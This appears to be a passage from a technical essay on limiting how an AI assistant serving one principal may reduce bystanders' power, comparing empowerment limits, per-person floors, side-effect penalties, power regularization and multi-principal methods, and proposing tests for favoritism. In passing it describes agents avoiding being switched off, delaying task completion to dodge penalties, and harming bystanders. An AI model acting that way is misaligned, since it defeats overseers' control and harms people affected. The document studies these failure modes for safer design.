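Many of the problems with membership arise because the assistant's objective adds people's power together. A designer could instead have the assistant serve one principal and limit what it may do to everyone else.

### A limit on total power

Heitzig and Potham sketch such a design in an appendix. The assistant infers the goals of its "current principal" and helps with them, but it may not take an action that it expects to lower people's total power in the long run. An action in situation *s* is permissible if

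E[−2^(−L(s′))] ≥ −2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ).

Here P(s) is the current inequality-averse total, s′ is the situation after the action, and L(s′) is the long-term version of the total from then on. The number η sets the aversion to inequality over time, and γ is the assistant's discount factor.

Both sides of the inequality are negative, so it is easier to read as a comparison of penalties. When η and the uncertainty parameter are both 1, the right side is the discounted total of everyone's penalties for lack of power if today's level continued forever. The left side is the total the assistant expects after the action. The action passes if the expected total is no larger than the total at today's level.

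Suppose Ann is the principal, Ben is a bystander, and each has 2 bits of power. With ξ = 1, each has a penalty of 1/4, so the penalties sum to 0.5. An action that permanently raises Ann to 4 bits and lowers Ben to 1.5 reduces the sum to 0.42, so the assistant may take it even though Ben loses power and gains nothing. If Ann gained the same amount, Ben could fall as low as 1.2 bits. When two people start with equal power, the bystander can lose up to 1/ξ bits, however much the principal gains.

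A bystander with more power than the principal gets less protection. If Ann, the principal, has 1 bit of power and Ben, a bystander, has 10, giving her one more bit could justify taking 8 from him. If Ann has 4 bits and Ben has 1, no gain to her could justify taking more than 0.17 bits from him.

The assistant can also offset harm to one bystander by helping another. Suppose Ann and Ben have 2 bits each and Carla has none. If the assistant gives Carla 1 bit, it could take 1.6 of Ben's 2 bits for Ann's benefit and still pass.

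Sometimes no action satisfies the limit. If Ben is ill and will lose power whatever the assistant does, the limit rules out even bringing him medicine that only slows the decline. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints of this kind might be impossible to satisfy. The designer would have to decide what the assistant does in that case.

### A floor for each person

The designer could instead set a separate floor for each bystander, so that nobody else's gain can offset Ben's loss. The floor could be the power he would have had under a reference policy, or a fixed minimum such as 1 bit. The table compares these rules in a case where Ann starts with 1 bit, Ben starts with 4, and the reference policy leaves both unchanged.

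| Ann and Ben after the action | Limit on total power, ξ = 1 | Ben keeps 4 bits | Ben keeps at least 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 bits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 5 and 3.9 bits | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 2 and 2 bits | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 3 and 1 bits | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A strict floor on bystanders' empowerment would forbid any action that lowers it for even one of them. A hospital robot could not enter a corridor if that briefly left a visitor with fewer places to go. The designer could allow small losses, but would have to measure them from a fixed baseline. If each action could instead lower Ben's empowerment by 0.1 bits from its current level, twenty actions could lower it by 2 bits.

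Floors based on a reference policy also preserve existing inequality. If Ben holds a key he never uses and Ann is locked in, the assistant must leave her there rather than take the key. A 1-bit minimum would allow it to take the key if Ben could still choose between two outcomes. This minimum also directly protects everyone's last choice. The inequality-averse total can do that for a large population only if ξ is very high.

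Any floor on empowerment measured in bits can miss a change in what a person can do. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment stays the same if one reachable state replaces another. An assistant could therefore block Ben's access to his workshop and give him access to a broom cupboard instead, without changing his empowerment score.

The closest published method to a floor for each person comes from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. In one version, their agent loses reward when other people's expected future rewards fall below their starting level, but gets no credit for raising them above it. Making Carla better off than she started therefore can't offset harm to Ben. The method doesn't prohibit harm, because a large enough reward for the agent's own task can still outweigh the penalty. Another version counts only the person who would be worst off.

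In most of their versions, the other people act after the agent has finished, so it could have a reason to put off the penalty by never finishing. The researchers prove that it will finish if every step lowers its total reward, future rewards are not discounted, and finishing is always possible.

### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, does check each state separately. It is the average, over all states *x*, of

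max(R(baseline; x) − R(now; x), 0),

where R measures how quickly and reliably the assistant could get to *x*. The measure would register the loss of the workshop if the assistant could no longer get in either. But if the assistant locks Ben out and keeps the key, it can still go everywhere itself and can easily undo what it did. The penalty is then small or zero.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent

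R − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / scale.

R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how much of auxiliary reward *i* the agent could still collect, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in grid tests. This works because many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue a few tends to stay able to pursue others.

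The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hinder useful changes.

The baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Some versions then put the vase back to be broken, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, an assistant that let Ben out to fetch something for Ann might lock him in again afterward. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented this in their tests, but it can miss other damage. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, the agent driving it gets no penalty for spilling coffee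 in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

Later work has changed how the penalty is calculated. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to do tasks it might receive later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other kinds of score and adjusts λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. To protect Ben, a designer would have to include his tasks among the future tasks in the first method, or define his losses as undesirable outcomes in the second.

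### Limiting what the assistant could do to someone

An assistant that holds Ben's only key and always opens the door for him may not reduce his empowerment, but he still depends on it. Li and Dennis (2023) measure this kind of dependence in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They define one agent's power over another as the most it could reduce the other's reward by changing a single action. Each agent maximizes its own task reward minus λ times its teammates' power over it.

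In one of their games, an option pays 3 but lets the other player reduce this to 0, while a safer option guarantees 2. The agent chooses the safer option when λ is more than 1/3, because 3 − 3λ is then less than 2. They also tested a cooking game in which using a shared pot was faster but let one cook ruin the other's soup. With the better of their two training methods, the agents' reward fell from about 105 to 94, while the damage either could do to the other fell from more than 200 to about 80.

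The method protects the agent that does the calculating. All the players were programs with the same reward. A designer who wanted to protect Ben would have to penalize the assistant's power over him. Even then, the measure of that power would not capture harm that builds up over many actions, and it would be zero if every action available to the assistant hurt Ben equally.

### Serving several principals

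The designer could also make Ben a principal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that infers several people's preferences from their behavior and maximizes the sum of their payoffs, though it could instead maximize the payoff of the person who gets least. People who share a robot have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Gibbard's theorem, from voting theory, implies that a procedure nobody can manipulate must limit the outcome to two possibilities, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures like these.

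In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem by having people show their preferences through work that already benefits them. People who pretend to want something else then lose part of that benefit. In one third of cases where three people vote on three options, people could gain by misrepresenting their preferences. This falls to one ninth if they care as much about the direct benefit from their own choice as about the robot's decision.

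Reliable people could still have an advantage. Suppose Carla wants tea for the office as much as Dan wants coffee, but Carla has β = 2 and Dan has β = 4. If the robot assumes they are equally reliable, it infers from Dan's more consistent choices that his preference is twice as strong, so it makes coffee. This follows from the model of choice, but neither paper tests it.

| Method | Whose power or reward it protects | What the assistant must know |
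|---|---|---|
| Limit on total power | Everyone's, combined | Each person's possible goals and behavior, and long-term effects |
| Floor for each person | Each bystander's, separately | The same, plus what each would have under the reference policy |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Other people's expected rewards | Which rewards they might have, and how likely each is |
| Relative reachability | The assistant's own access to states | Which states lead to which, and what happens if it does nothing |
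| Attainable utility preservation | The assistant's own ability to earn rewards | A set of rewards, which can be random, and the effect of doing nothing |
| Power regularization | The calculating agent's reward | What teammates could do, tested in a simulator that can be reset |
| Multi-principal assistance games | The payoffs of all principals | Everyone's preferences, inferred from behavior that may mislead |

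### Whether knowing people's goals helps

Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals the person is likely to have, which would combine empowerment with goal inference. The weights start out equal and change as the assistant observes the person, so the sum over goals becomes a weighted average. The designer sets how fast the assistant learns and forgets.

Knowing Ann's goal can reduce what the assistant takes from Ben. Suppose Ben holds the keys to four rooms, and the assistant subtracts 0.1 bits for the effort of taking each one. If it has no information about Ann's goals, her second, third and fourth keys add 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits, so it takes all four. If it assigns a 97% probability to her wanting the library and 1% to each of the other rooms, the other three keys together add only 0.04 bits, so it takes the library key and leaves Ben the rest.

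But an assistant that knows Ann's goal can hurt Ben if he is in her way. In the random grids of Yang and colleagues, assistants that inferred the user's goal harmed bystanders more often than assistants that maximized empowerment, especially when they could freeze the bystander. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal. The empowerment calculation already allows for those movements because it assumes the bystander moves at random. The researchers did not test this explanation.

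Knowing Ben's goals makes his protection more precise but narrower. If the assistant is 97% sure that he wants his workshop, blocking it lowers his score by 5.1 bits instead of 0.42, while blocking all three other rooms lowers it by only 0.04 bits instead of 2. If the estimate is wrong, he has almost no protection for the room he actually wants. An assistant that works with Ann all day will probably make more of these mistakes about Ben than about her.

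### Five tests for favoritism

No established test exists for this kind of favoritism. The procedure in the table combines methods and formulas from the work described so far, and no published study appears to have used all five of its tests together.

| Test | Held fixed | Recorded | Sign of favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two people's abilities | Their goals, starting options and positions, and who is principal | Whom the assistant helps, and at whose expense | The choice changes with the swap |
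| Offer a costly change of principal | Both people's abilities, and the assistant's other options | The highest price it pays to cause or prevent the change | It pays to move the role to one person, or to keep it there |
| Vary one person's β | The other person's β, and the help on offer | Each person's share of the help | The shares change with β |
| Use several reference policies | The trained assistant, the layout and the starting positions | Each bystander's power under every policy | The principal gains and a bystander loses, whichever policy is the baseline |
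| Add and remove people | The power of everyone who stays | How the assistant treats those who stay, and what it pays to admit or exclude someone | It pays to exclude someone, or moves help between those who stay |

For the ability swap, suppose Ben has the six-item menu from earlier and Ann, the principal, has one item. Ann wants something on Ben's menu, and the assistant can move the menu to her, which would leave Ben with one item. In the first run, Ann has β = 2 and Ben has β = 4, and in the second they swap β values. The menu is worth 1.1 bits to whoever has β = 2 and 2.3 bits to whoever has β = 4.

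| The assistant maximizes | Ann β = 2, Ben β = 4 | Ann β = 4, Ben β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's power alone | Moves the menu | Moves the menu |
| Ann's goals, with a limit on total power | Leaves it | Moves the menu |
| Ann's goals, with a floor for Ben at his present power | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| The plain sum of their power | Leaves it | Moves the menu |

Under the limit on total power, the sum of penalties with ξ = 1 is 1.20 when the person with β = 4 has the menu and 1.47 when the person with β = 2 has it. A principal may therefore take the menu from a less reliable bystander but not from a more reliable one, whatever the value of ξ. So an assistant that serves one principal can still move power toward the more capable person while obeying a limit meant to protect everyone.

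The assistant that counts only Ann's power passes this test because it favors her at any level of ability. The tester could detect this by repeating both runs with Ben as the principal.

A trained assistant won't behave the same way every time, so each arrangement needs many runs. With 100 runs of each, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two arrangements could easily be due to chance.

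To measure how much an assistant will give up to make or prevent a change of principal, the tester should raise the amount until the assistant refuses. In the earlier office example, a role-based assistant should give up as many as 18 bits to replace Ann with Ben, while one that names Ann should give up as many as 18 bits to keep her. The tester can then repeat the test with two equally capable people. If the assistant still gives up bits for a change, the two people's abilities can't be the reason.

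Varying β can give opposite results depending on the kind of help available, because the assistant tends to give extra options to reliable people and clearer labels to less reliable ones. The tester should therefore test both kinds of help. Changing the person's actual β while keeping the assistant's estimate fixed, and then doing the reverse, can also show whether a bias comes from how people behave or from what the assistant assumes about them.

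A tester could compare the assistant with three reference policies: one that acts randomly, one that does nothing, and one that does nothing only at the step in question. The results should list each bystander separately, since an average could hide one person's large loss. They should also record which places each person can reach, since someone could lose access to a workshop and gain access to a cupboard without changing the number of reachable places.

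Tests that add and remove people would reveal a loophole in the limit on total power. Suppose again that Ann and Ben have 2 bits each and Carla has none, so the penalties sum to 1.5. Admitting Eva with 2 bits would raise the sum to 1.75, so the limit forbids it. But if the limit counts only current members, it would allow the assistant to exclude Carla, take both of Ben's bits and give Ann one more, because the sum would fall to 1.13.
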